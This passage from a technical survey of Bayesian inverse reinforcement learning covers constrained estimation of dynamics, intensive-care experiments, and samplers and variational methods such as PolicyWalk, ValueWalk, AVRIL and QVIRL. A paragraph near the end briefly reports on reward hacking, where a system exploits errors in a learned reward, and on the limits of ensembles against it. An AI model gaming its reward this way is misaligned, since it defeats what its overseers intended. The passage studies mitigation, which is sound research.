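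Sampling is slow because every move requires solving a planning problem. In Gridworld it took about 14,400 seconds (four hours), while the quadratic programme took 0.3 seconds. When the simulated expert was fully optimal, sampling took 15,284 seconds in Gridworld and 5,493 seconds in Randomworlds, while the quadratic programme took 4.4 seconds and 0.9 seconds, respectively.

The small δ may add to the computation required. It spreads the log-odds for untried actions over a range of thousands, while a few recorded transitions confine those for familiar actions to a range of one or two. A step size that suits the familiar actions therefore barely changes the log-odds for untried ones. *Geodesic Monte Carlo on Embedded Manifolds* (2013) reports that two related samplers, which use other coordinates, also perform poorly when the Dirichlet parameters are small.

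### The rival estimator based on softmax choices

The main rival for estimating dynamics from choices comes from Herman and colleagues. They assume an expert who follows a softmax choice model with β = 1 and whose Q-values allow for the randomness of later choices. The value of a state is therefore

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

instead of the largest Q-value. The method looks for the parameters that maximise the likelihood given in the first section, which covers both the recorded actions and the recorded transitions. It computes the Q-values, finds how they would change with each parameter, takes a small step uphill and repeats. Benac and colleagues call this estimator maximum causal entropy, and they fix the reward at its known value when they use it. They point out that a search of this kind can stop at a local optimum and that its solution need not satisfy any hard constraint.

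The softmax estimator is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In the intensive-care study, rewards run from 10 to 60 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the value of a state can range from 200 to 1,200. A difference of 5 in value between two treatments is tiny on that scale, but with β = 1 it implies that clinicians choose the better treatment 148 times as often as the worse one. Fitting β as well would have made the comparison fairer to this method.

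### Results in simulated worlds

Gridworld is a five-by-five grid with a reward of 10 at a goal in one corner. Each move subtracts 0.1, and certain tiles, called soft walls, subtract 5. A move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends on one of the tiles next to the intended one. The transfer task moves the soft walls. Randomworlds have 15 states and five actions, and each action can lead to five randomly chosen next states. Their transfer task reverses the ranking of the states.

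The table gives the percentage of all states, including those the expert never visited, in which each method's preferred action was near-optimal under the true dynamics. In these tests the expert had more than one acceptable action in about 40 per cent of states. For the two posteriors, Benac and colleagues found the optimal policy for each of 5,000 samples and averaged the policies.

| Method | Gridworld | Gridworld, transfer | Randomworlds | Randomworlds, transfer |
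|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted model (maximum likelihood) | 37 | 39 | 43 | 46 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 65 | 50 | 54 | 46 |
| Quadratic programme | 65 | 51 | 76 | 50 |
| Unconstrained posterior | 38 | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Constrained posterior | 78 | 64 | 75 | 38 |

The constrained posterior was clearly the best method in Gridworld. Benac and colleagues suggest that averaging many policies makes the agent explore somewhat, so it doesn't keep walking into the same wall. This could explain higher total rewards, but it explains the scores in the table less well, because they are based only on the most probable action in each state.

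In the Randomworlds transfer task, the constrained posterior scored 38 per cent, below the counted model's 46 per cent. The likely cause is the Dirichlet posterior it is built on. When δ is 0.001, each untried action in a typical draw almost always leads to a single random state. The planner then picks whichever untried action happens to lead somewhere good, and that action changes from draw to draw, so averaging the resulting policies leaves little useful information. The unconstrained posterior shows the same weakness, since it did worse than the counted model, which is its mean. It scored 19 per cent in Randomworlds with a fully optimal expert, about the same as guessing among five actions when only one is right. The constraints raised its transfer score from 31 to 38 per cent, but left it below the counted model's.

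The constrained posterior also scores badly on distance from the true transition probabilities. In Gridworld, its total distance was 159, compared with 141 for the counted model and 137 for the quadratic programme. But this measure penalises any method that expresses uncertainty through varied samples. For an untried move from a tile that isn't on the edge of the grid, the absolute errors of a uniform estimate add up to 1.6. The errors of a model in which the move always leads to one randomly chosen tile add up to 1.92 on average, even though averaging many such models gives the uniform estimate.

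Hard constraints helped most in the worst cases. Benac and colleagues report the CVaR of the total reward over the worst 1 per cent of data sets. In Gridworld it was 105 for the constrained posterior, 104 for the quadratic programme, 56 for maximum causal entropy and −5 for the counted model. One per cent of 100 data sets is a single data set, so the exact figures mean little, but the methods rank in the same order at 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, maximum causal entropy does about as well as the two constrained methods.

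### How much of the score the constraints guarantee

In a state the expert visited, the constraints force the optimal policy to choose an action the expert took. In the simulations these actions are near-optimal by design, so both constrained methods are certain to score 100 per cent in every visited state. The 2023 paper reports 100 per cent accuracy in states where the expert has one right action, and explains that the constraints enforce this result. The counted model scores 67 per cent in those states after 15 episodes and 83 per cent after 300.

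A lookup table of the expert's recorded actions would have the same guarantee without any model of the dynamics. If the log covers half the states and each state has one right action out of five, copying the expert where possible and guessing elsewhere would score 60 per cent. None of the three versions includes this comparison, so the standard task provides little evidence that the learned dynamics are accurate.

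The ranking of actions within the near-optimal set is a better test because the constraints do not determine it. In the 2023 experiments with three states of this kind, the constrained posterior found the best action in 53 per cent of them after 15 episodes, compared with 44 per cent for the counted model. After 300 episodes, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent. With six such states and 300 episodes, the policy from the posterior lost 8.8 units of value in total, slightly less than the expert's 9.4. The posterior therefore improves modestly on copying the expert, though the results on the transfer tasks show that the benefit depends on the environment.

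### Intensive-care patients with low blood pressure

The real data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 admissions of adults whose mean arterial pressure fell to 65 mmHg or below, which provided about 100,000 transitions. They sorted patients into 36 states by oxygenation, blood pressure, kidney function and level of consciousness. The four possible actions were no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), intravenous fluid, and both treatments.

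The reward starts at 60 and falls by 10 for each level by which oxygenation, blood pressure or kidney function is worse than the best category. The transfer task leaves out oxygenation. An action counts as an accepted treatment in a state if clinicians used it in at least 5 per cent of visits to that state, which excludes occasional slips.

These are the results for ε = 5, in per cent except for the last column:

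| Method | Best action | Near-optimal action | Best, transfer | Near-optimal, transfer | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted model | 33 | 52 | 34 | 58 | 61 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 31 | 56 | 32 | 68 | 47 |
| Quadratic programme | 51 | 100 | 52 | 97 | 0 |
| Unconstrained posterior | 31 | 51 | 34 | 58 | 58 |
| Constrained posterior | 49 | 100 | 47 | 90 | 0 |

As in the simulations, the constraints guarantee the two scores of 100 per cent. Nobody knows these patients' true dynamics, so actions can only be judged against what the clinicians did. Agreement with the clinicians is weaker evidence on the transfer task, because they were not pursuing the changed reward. The quadratic programme took about two seconds and scored as well as or slightly better than the posterior in every column.

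The constraints may provide little information about an untried treatment. For example, the clinicians never gave fluid alone in a state with moderately poor oxygenation, low blood pressure and poor kidney function. For this treatment, the counted model made all 36 next states equally likely. Maximum causal entropy predicted one next state with certainty, which Benac and colleagues rightly call unrealistic. The quadratic programme gave the highest probabilities to improvements in blood pressure or kidney function, or to no change, but its probabilities were still close to uniform. Benac and colleagues attribute this to a uniform prior. The solver's choice among equally good solutions probably contributed too, because the loss doesn't include unrecorded transitions.

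The 36 states also leave out much of what clinicians see at the bedside. If clinicians give vasopressors to patients who look sicker than the four measurements suggest, the counts will make vasopressors seem less effective than they are. The constraints cannot correct this, because they assume that every patient in a state is alike.

### Using Bayesian regret to predict transfer

A posterior can do one thing a point estimate cannot, which is to warn that a new task depends on something the demonstrations left open. Benac and colleagues measure this with Bayesian regret. Let V(T′, T) be the expected total reward of a policy that is optimal for dynamics T′ when the true dynamics are T. Bayesian regret is the average of

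V(T, T) − V(T′, T)

over all pairs of posterior samples T and T′. It is the expected cost of planning with one plausible model when another is true.

In the running example with a uniform prior and p2 at most 0.69, a1 is the best action under every sample, so the regret on the original task is zero. If a1 is unavailable and the alternative to a2 works half the time, a2 is the best action under 28 per cent of samples and the alternative is best under the rest. The regret is then about 0.67, and the alternative's value is 4.75.

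In both simulated environments, regret was higher on the transfer task, and data sets with lower regret tended to yield higher rewards. This supports using regret as a warning. However, some of the correlation would arise anyway, because visiting more states reduces regret and improves the policy on any task.

The intensive-care results are less consistent. With ε = 5, the constrained posterior's regret rose from 2.49 on the original task to 2.80 on the transfer task, in line with its lower matching score there. On transfer, regret fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with ε = 10 and from 1.02 to 0.56 with ε = 15, even though the near-optimal matching scores were again worse.

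Part of the problem is that rewards range over 50 points in the original task and 30 in the transfer task. As a share of that range, regret with ε = 10 rises from 1.1 per cent in the original task to 1.5 per cent in the transfer task, which restores the expected order. With ε = 15, it is nearly the same in both, at 2.0 and 1.9 per cent. Anyone comparing regret between tasks should first divide it by the reward range.

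Regret measures only how much the samples agree with one another. If the prior on p2 were Beta(0.001, 0.001), p2 would be close to zero in nearly all the samples, and the regret in the running example would drop below 0.01 without any new information about a2.

### Missing a good action when visits are few

The constraints wrongly treat a good action as bad if the expert doesn't take it in a few visits. When the expert chooses at random between two equally good actions, the probability that the expert takes only one of them in k visits is 2^(1−k).

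Whether the simulations expose this error depends on how Benac and colleagues generated the data, and they give two accounts. In the main text of the 2024 paper, each Gridworld data set consists of five episodes of 15 steps, and each Randomworlds data set consists of three episodes of ten steps. If visits were spread evenly, each state would be visited three times in Gridworld and twice in Randomworlds. In a state with two good actions, one would then be missing from the log 25 per cent of the time in Gridworld and 50 per cent of the time in Randomworlds. In the appendix, they choose a set of states and sample every near-optimal action in each of them, ten times in Gridworld and five times in Randomworlds, so no good action is missing in the chosen states.

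Their plots show performance against the percentage of states covered, which is easier to control with the appendix's procedure. If they used that procedure, the published simulations never test the method's main weakness. The 2023 experiments did use episodes, but the algorithm received the expert's policy as an input, so it could not make this mistake either. Even if the error occurred, it would not lower scores on the original task, because the remaining action is still a good one, but it would lower scores on transfer tasks that need the missing action.

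The 2023 paper assumes that experts choose evenly among near-optimal actions, so the probability of k choices of a1 in a row is 1 if only a1 is near-optimal and 2^(−k) if a2 is near-optimal too. The analyst can keep the dynamics that make both actions near-optimal and multiply their weight by 2^(−k) instead of deleting them. In the running example, these dynamics have values of p2 between 0.69 and 0.91. With a uniform prior, their total probability is 7 per cent after two choices of a1 and 1 per cent after five. With this method the weights depend on the number of visits, as they should, but they will be wrong if clinicians habitually favour one of several equally good drugs.

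### Whether one chain can reach every region

The feasible region can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose actions a1 and a2 each lead to a state X or a state Y, and the expert always takes a1. Action a1 leads to X half the time, and a2 does so with unknown probability r. The goal, worth 10, follows from Y with probability 0.3 and from X with unknown probability q. With ε = 0.5, the constraint is

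9.025 × (0.5 − r) × (q − 0.3) ≥ 0.5

This holds if X is better than Y and a2 reaches X less often than a1 does, or if X is worse than Y and a2 reaches X more often. Any path between these two regions passes through models in which the two actions are equally good, and the constraint forbids those.

With uniform priors on r and q, the second region has 17 per cent of the probability. If the log has no data on what happens after X, the quadratic programme will never start the chain there. The counted model sets q to 0.5, which makes X look better than Y, so the programme always puts r below 0.5. In a new task that rewards reaching X, a1 would be the best choice under every sample from this chain, though a2 is better with probability 17 per cent. Such cases are most likely when the log covers few states.

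The problem is well known for Hamiltonian methods. *Sampling from high-dimensional, multimodal distributions using automatically tuned, tempered Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) notes that a path starting in one region cannot reach a disconnected one, and proposes adding a broad, very low density that connects the regions. An easier check is to run several chains from different starting points. For example, changing the assumed value of q in the quadratic programme would provide a starting point in the second region.

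Even within one region, a chain may take a long time to move away from its starting point. Gridworld has 2,400 free probabilities, and the intensive-care model has 5,040. *Resonances in reflective Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Kroupa, Csányi and Handley, 2025) studied samplers that, like this one, bounce off walls without locating them exactly. In spheres and cubes with many dimensions, samples started from one point spread out slowly. *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026) compared several constrained samplers on a family of test problems. Some based on reflection became inaccurate as the dimension grew, while slice samplers, which draw from the feasible part of a line through the current point, stayed accurate.

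These tests used simpler shapes than the constraints on transition probabilities, so they are a reason to check the sampler but only weak evidence that it failed. The rejection rate of 20 to 60 per cent does not show that the sampler explored well, because a chain that takes tiny steps is rarely rejected but explores very little. Comparing several chains on the quantities that matter for the decision is more informative.

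### When the reward is also unknown

Benac and colleagues treat the reward as known and leave learning it jointly with the dynamics to future work. Herman and colleagues' original method estimates both, but gives only a point estimate. It distinguishes three unknowns: the reward, the true dynamics and the dynamics the expert believes in. The expert's choices are evidence about the reward and the expert's beliefs, while the recorded transitions are evidence about the true dynamics. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assume that the expert's beliefs are correct, so the choices are also evidence about the true dynamics.

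They tested the method on navigation across a satellite image, where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent of the time in forest. Estimating everything together gave more accurate dynamics and policies than first counting transitions and then inferring the reward, especially with few demonstrations. The learned model also worked better on a second image. However, the reward had only two unknown weights, and all squares with the same terrain shared their transition probabilities, so the dynamics had 45 parameters. This meant that a move observed in one part of the forest was evidence about every other part. Randomworlds lack this advantage because each action's probabilities are independent of all the others.

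Without such restrictions, a joint posterior faces the ambiguity described earlier, in which some reward can explain the expert's choices under any dynamics. In the running example with an unknown goal value w, the first constraint is

0.95w(0.8 − p2) ≥ 1

The constraint requires p2 to be at most 0.69 for w = 10, at most 0.79 for w = 100, and above 0.9 for w = −10. The positive and negative solutions form two separate regions, so a chain that starts with a positive w will never reveal the other region. The constraint also excludes every w between about −5.3 and 1.3, even though an expert who always picks the better action would behave the same for any positive w. That exclusion comes entirely from ε, which has the same units as the reward and no clear meaning until the analyst fixes the reward's scale.

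## Computing a posterior over reward functions

When the dynamics are known and only the reward is unknown, Bayes' rule is easy to write down but takes a lot of computation to apply. The probability of each recorded choice depends on Q-values, and finding these for a candidate reward means solving a planning problem. In the running example this takes one multiplication, because the episode ends after one step. In a task where the state is a camera image, it can mean training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such training easily takes hours and a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. At three hours each, 5,000 candidates would take about 20 months. Demonstrations from experts with different aims require even more computation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel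 Gibbs Sampling* (2026) sorts such demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward, and needs parallel computing because the amount of computation grows with the number of groups.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir reduced the cost by planning only when necessary. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions:

1. Pick a random reward function R on the grid and find its optimal policy π.
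2. Pick a neighbour of R at random and compute the Q-values of π under it.
3. If another action now beats π's choice in some state, update π with a few steps of policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy and switching to better actions.
4. Move to the neighbour with probability min(1, r), where r is its posterior density divided by that of R. Otherwise stay at R and count it again.
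5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the results.

Step 2 saves computation because the Q-values for a fixed policy are linear in the rewards and therefore quick to update. In the two-state example with rewards x in A and y in B, moving to B and staying there is optimal whenever y is at least x. PolicyWalk therefore has to plan again only when the chain crosses the line y = x.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the chain mixes rapidly, meaning that its samples soon stop depending on where it started. For N states and a fixed accuracy, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to N². The proof requires a uniform prior and a largest allowed reward, Rmax, that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that the limit on Rmax is hardly a restriction, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

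However, shrinking the rewards weakens the evidence from the demonstrations. With 100 states, Rmax might be 0.01. If the goal in the running example is worth at most 0.01, p2 is 0.5 and β is 1, the expert picks a1 between 49.93 and 50.07 per cent of the time, so the demonstrations barely change the prior. Rescaling the inferred rewards afterwards cannot restore the lost information. Multiplying β by 100 would restore it, but the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with β. Even with Rmax = 1/N, β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound contains a factor of e⁸⁰, which is more than 10³⁴. The proof also assumes that there are only as many recorded choices as states. In practice, the theorem therefore gives little assurance that a chain has run for long enough.

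### Learning the likelihood from other tasks

Kernel-density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, or KD-BIRL, does no planning while it samples. As described earlier, Mandyam and colleagues estimate the likelihood from tasks whose rewards are known:

p(s, a | R) = Σ K(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) × K′(R, Rⱼ) / Σ K′(R, Rⱼ)

The sums run over all records j from the earlier tasks. The kernels K and K′ are largest when the two items they compare are identical and fall towards zero as the distance between the items grows.

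Suppose p2 is 0.5 and there are two earlier tasks, with goals worth 2 and 12. Softmax experts with β = 1 would choose a1 64 per cent of the time in the first task and 97 per cent in the second. A candidate goal worth 7 is equally far from both, so KD-BIRL estimates the probability of a1 as the average, 80 per cent, while the softmax formula gives 88 per cent. Earlier tasks with goals worth about 7 would close this gap.

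The earlier tasks need to cover the space of possible rewards. With the Gaussian kernels and Euclidean distances that Mandyam and colleagues use, the estimate depends on a candidate reward only through how much closer it is to some known rewards than to others. Three known reward functions can therefore provide information about at most two directions in the reward space, however many demonstrations come with them. In a five-by-five grid with 25 unknown rewards and three earlier reward functions, the posterior mean pointed to the correct corner but gave wrong rewards in other states.

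Mandyam and colleagues recommend describing the reward with a few features instead. In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features and used four earlier tasks, just enough to inform all three weights. With fewer than 1,000 records from the new task, rewards sampled by KD-BIRL led to policies at least as good as those from AVRIL, a faster method described below. They also prove that with unlimited data and good coverage, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one, although the data still cannot distinguish among those rewards.

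The formula estimates the probability of the state as well as the action. If the earlier hospitals had sicker patients, KD-BIRL would treat that difference as evidence about what the new clinicians want.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) also avoids planning, but it uses a different kind of data, people's judgements about which of two demonstrations is better. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst adds up each demonstration's features once and can then compute its total reward under any candidate weights with very little arithmetic. The method works for tasks with visual input, but most logs don't include such judgements.

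### ValueWalk samples Q-values

Planning is needed to go from rewards to Q-values, but not to go back. Rearranging the Q-value formula gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the two-state example, the Q-values in A are 8.1 for staying and 9 for switching, and those in B are 10 for staying and 8.1 for switching. The best values are therefore 9 in A and 10 in B, or 8.1 and 9 after multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9. Subtracting the next state's discounted best value from each Q-value gives rewards of 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 for staying in A, 9 − 9 = 0 for switching from A to B, 10 − 9 = 1 for staying in B, and 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 for switching from B to A. These match the original table.

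*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes a full set of Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, converts them to rewards and evaluates the prior density at those rewards. It then multiplies the prior density by the determinant of I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs when the next action is always the best one. The determinant is needed because the prior is over rewards, while the sampler moves among Q-values.

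In the two-state example, the determinant is 0.19 for Q-values that favour switching in both states and 0.01 for those that favour staying in both. Leaving it out would inflate the posterior weight of the second group by a factor of 19 relative to the first. Keeping the determinant is safer, although Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made no significant difference in practice. This is probably because their demonstrations left little doubt about the best policy, which makes the determinant nearly the same for every sample.

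All these steps are differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method described earlier for sampling dynamics under hard constraints. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
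| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Its better sampler accounts for a factor of 13, and working with Q-values accounts for a factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take 13 minutes with ValueWalk and almost three days with PolicyWalk. In the smallest grid, the two methods' samples did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards.

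For continuous states, a neural network represents the Q-values, and the method samples the network's parameters. This version computes rewards only at a chosen set of points and omits the determinant, so its samples are approximate. Without a model of the dynamics, it uses each recorded next state in place of the average over next states. For example, if the log contained a single attempt at a1 and it succeeded, the method would treat a1 as certain to succeed. On three standard control tasks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

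### How an approximation can erase uncertainty

Variational inference is fast because it replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member, q, closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness penalises q heavily for assigning probability to improbable models but only lightly for leaving out probable ones.

The simplest choice is a mean-field Gaussian, which treats all the unknowns as independent. Take again the rewards x and y from the two-state example, with independent standard normal priors and demonstrations that inform only their difference. If the evidence about the difference has a variance of 0.01, the posterior's precision matrix, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, is

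[[101, −100], [−100, 101]]

Inverting the precision matrix gives each reward a variance of 0.50 and the two rewards a correlation of 0.99. A mean-field Gaussian gives each reward a variance of only 1/101, or 0.0099.

| | True variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| y | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| x + y | 2 | 0.02 |
| y − x | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The approximation makes the variance of the sum a hundred times too small, even though the data contain no information about the sum. A nominal 90 per cent interval for x would contain the true value about 18 per cent of the time. More demonstrations make this worse, because stronger evidence about the difference shrinks the mean-field variance towards zero while the true variance stays near 0.5.

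Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that for any Gaussian posterior with correlations, the mean-field variances are never too large and at least one is too small. For other posteriors, they found that the variances were too small on average, though not in every case. They also describe high-dimensional problems in which every variance is far too small even though the optimiser's measure of mismatch per unknown is close to zero. A good final score from the optimiser is therefore no evidence that the intervals are right.

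Changing the measure of closeness only changes which quantities the approximation gets wrong. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that an approximation without correlations cannot get the variances, the precisions and the overall spread all correct. An approximation of this kind that gave x and y their true variances of 0.50 would give their difference a variance of 1 instead of 0.01. If the demonstrations showed that y exceeds x by 1, about 16 per cent of samples would then rank the two states in the wrong order.

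### Why AVRIL is overconfident

AVRIL, short for Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning, is Chan and van der Schaar's method. It trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for each reward, which define the distribution q, and the other gives a single estimate of each Q-value. Training maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) − KL(q(R), p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

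The first term favors Q-values that predict the expert's actions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third, weighted by λ, makes this distribution assign high density to the reward implied by the Q-values.

AVRIL needs no separate planning step, but its Q-network represents only one Q-function that could explain the behaviour. The true posterior includes many, each with its own rewards, and much of the uncertainty about the reward comes from not knowing which Q-function is right. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the use of one Q-function "theoretically suspect".

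The formula also shows why λ matters so much. Suppose the prior is standard normal and the Q-values imply a reward of 0. The terms that depend on the variance v are then

½(1 − λ) log v − ½v

which is largest at v = 1 − λ. The variance is 0.9 when λ is 0.1, 0.1 when λ is 0.9, and zero when λ is 1 or more. The number of demonstrations makes no difference, because each recorded step adds the same terms.

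Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested AVRIL in a three-by-three grid. With λ at 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was almost the same as the prior. At 0.2, the posterior's standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. At 0.5, it was nearly zero in eight states.

AVRIL still predicts actions well. On intensive-care records, it had the highest accuracy of the methods compared at predicting when clinicians would use a ventilator or antibiotics. Chan and van der Schaar checked its uncertainty only by mapping the standard deviation on one grid, where it was highest in states the expert had not visited. The original version never updates the reward in unvisited states, so such a map provides little evidence that the standard deviations are correct.

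### QVIRL keeps the correlations

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or QVIRL, is a later method by Bajgar and colleagues. It combines ValueWalk's use of Q-values with the speed of optimisation, and it works as follows:

1. A neural network gives a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value of each state and action, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. Q-values with similar embeddings are highly correlated.
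2. An approximate formula gives the probability of each recorded action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. With two actions, this is the softmax probability with the average gap in Q-values divided by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of the gap.
3. The inverse Bellman equation turns the distribution over Q-values into one over rewards.
4. Training maximises the log of the probabilities from step 2, minus the divergence between the reward distribution and the prior.

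For example, if the average gap is 2.85 and β is 1, the expert picks a1 94.5 per cent of the time when the gap is certain. When the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability of picking a1 is 81 per cent. The method has to model correlations because uncertainty shared by all the actions in a state cancels out of the gap.

Step 3 requires another approximation, because the largest of several Gaussian values is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which replaces the larger of two values with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then repeats this with each remaining action in turn. For two independent standard normal Q-values, the larger has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. A cruder option uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This underestimates the value of the next state and so overestimates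 the reward. Bajgar and colleagues still recommend the cruder option for a first implementation, since it usually works well.

QVIRL's loss can overstate the uncertainty about rewards the data have already settled, although this may not be apparent with small data sets. Standard variational inference averages the log-probability of each action over q, whereas QVIRL takes the log of the average probability, so a wide distribution over the gap in value between two actions can fit the data as well as a narrow one. Suppose an expert repeatedly makes a one-step choice between two rewards with standard normal priors, and picks the better option 75 per cent of the time with β = 1. The prior variance of the gap is 2. The true posterior variance approaches zero as choices accumulate, but the variance that minimises QVIRL's loss never falls below about 1.5. The resulting intervals are too wide, which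 is less dangerous than AVRIL's error.

### The test on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. They gave each method the dynamics, the correct β, and five demonstrations of five steps each. They used ten separate grids to choose the λ that brought AVRIL's posterior closest to ValueWalk's.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
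| True rewards inside the 90 per cent interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Average log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

In the last row, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

The result is clear evidence against AVRIL's intervals. QVIRL's coverage of 90.1 per cent is only weak evidence for its intervals, because the true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the methods used as their prior, so returning the prior unchanged would also have given about 90 per cent. If that distribution's standard deviation is 3, the prior's average log-density would have been about −2.52, only slightly below ValueWalk's −2.43. Twenty-five recorded steps provide little information about 64 rewards. The policy scores are better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful, and its reward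 distributions were also much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were. The test doesn't show whether QVIRL's intervals become narrow enough when there are many demonstrations.

### Atari games and the limits of a Gaussian

QVIRL is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on 20 demonstrations each of the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. Training on one graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders. They compared QVIRL with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and IQ-Learn, which finds a point estimate of the Q-values.

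| | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood, Pong | Log-likelihood, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.8 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1 | −5.2 |

QVIRL played nearly as well as IQ-Learn and gave much higher probability to the expert's actions in held-out games. It is much less overconfident than the other methods. But if the log-likelihoods are averages per action, its predicted probabilities are still poor, because guessing evenly among Pong's usual six actions would score −1.8. No reference posterior exists for these games, so nobody can check QVIRL's reward intervals directly.

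The Atari version of QVIRL also differs from the one in the coverage test. Atari has too many states to compare the whole reward function with the prior, so QVIRL compares the two on small batches of states. Bayes' rule then no longer fixes the balance between the prior and the data, so the analyst has to set it with a weight, also called λ. The results from small grids don't show how sensitive the intervals are to this weight.

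A Gaussian is also symmetric, unlike many reward posteriors. In a small grid with an obstacle whose reward was −30, ValueWalk's posterior for that reward was strongly skewed. An expert who walks around an obstacle shows that its reward is low, but gives little evidence of how low. QVIRL's risk-averse policies did worse than ValueWalk's in bad cases, which Bajgar and colleagues attribute to the less accurate tails of QVIRL's posterior. They suggest transforming the Gaussian to allow for skew.

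That would not help when the posterior has separate peaks. Suppose the goal in the running example is worth either 10 or −10, and p2 is unknown. One Gaussian can cover one peak and miss the other, or cover both and put its highest density near zero, far from both values.

### Ensembles as a cheap substitute

An ensemble consists of several copies of a network trained from different random starting points, and many researchers treat the spread of the copies' outputs as a posterior. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different starting points were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the copies end up at different peaks of the posterior, which a single Gaussian cannot cover. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of copies.

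The copies can differ from one another and still have the wrong spread. In the example with rewards x and y, training adjusts the difference but leaves the sum at its starting value. If the starting values come from a standard normal distribution, each reward has a final variance of 0.5, which happens to be correct. If the starting values instead have a standard deviation of 0.1, the final variance is 0.005. With weight decay, a common setting that pulls all parameters towards zero, every copy ends with the same sum and the uncertainty disappears. One remedy is to pull each copy towards its own random draw from the prior, which keeps the variance at 0.5 here.

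Researchers disagree about whether ordinary ensembles count as Bayesian. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the true posterior, though ensembles often perform better than variational methods. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that ensembles are equivalent to Bayesian inference with a very flexible prior fitted to the data. This equivalence is little help when rewards are only partially identified, because the data cannot determine how wide the prior should be in directions where the likelihood is flat.

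The spread can also be too large for a given purpose. *RewardUQ* (2026) studies networks that learn to score a language model's answers from people's comparisons. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change any comparison, so two copies of a network can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. The analyst should remove such constants before measuring the spread, unless the decision depends on them.

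Copies can also share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced but did not prevent reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in a learned reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones, which are likely when all the copies start from the same pretrained model. In a test in *Position* (2025), the spread stayed low even where the whole ensemble was biased. An exact posterior would not fix errors from a wrong choice model either, since every sample would assume the same model.

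Ensembles are therefore useful as a warning when the copies disagree, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with an ensemble of IQ-Learn models on two control tasks, but they did not include the ensemble in the coverage test. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends computing a Gaussian posterior for only the last layer of a single network, which takes less compute than an ensemble. This keeps the correlations between that layer's weights but ignores uncertainty about the features the earlier layers learned.

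### Choosing a method and checking its output

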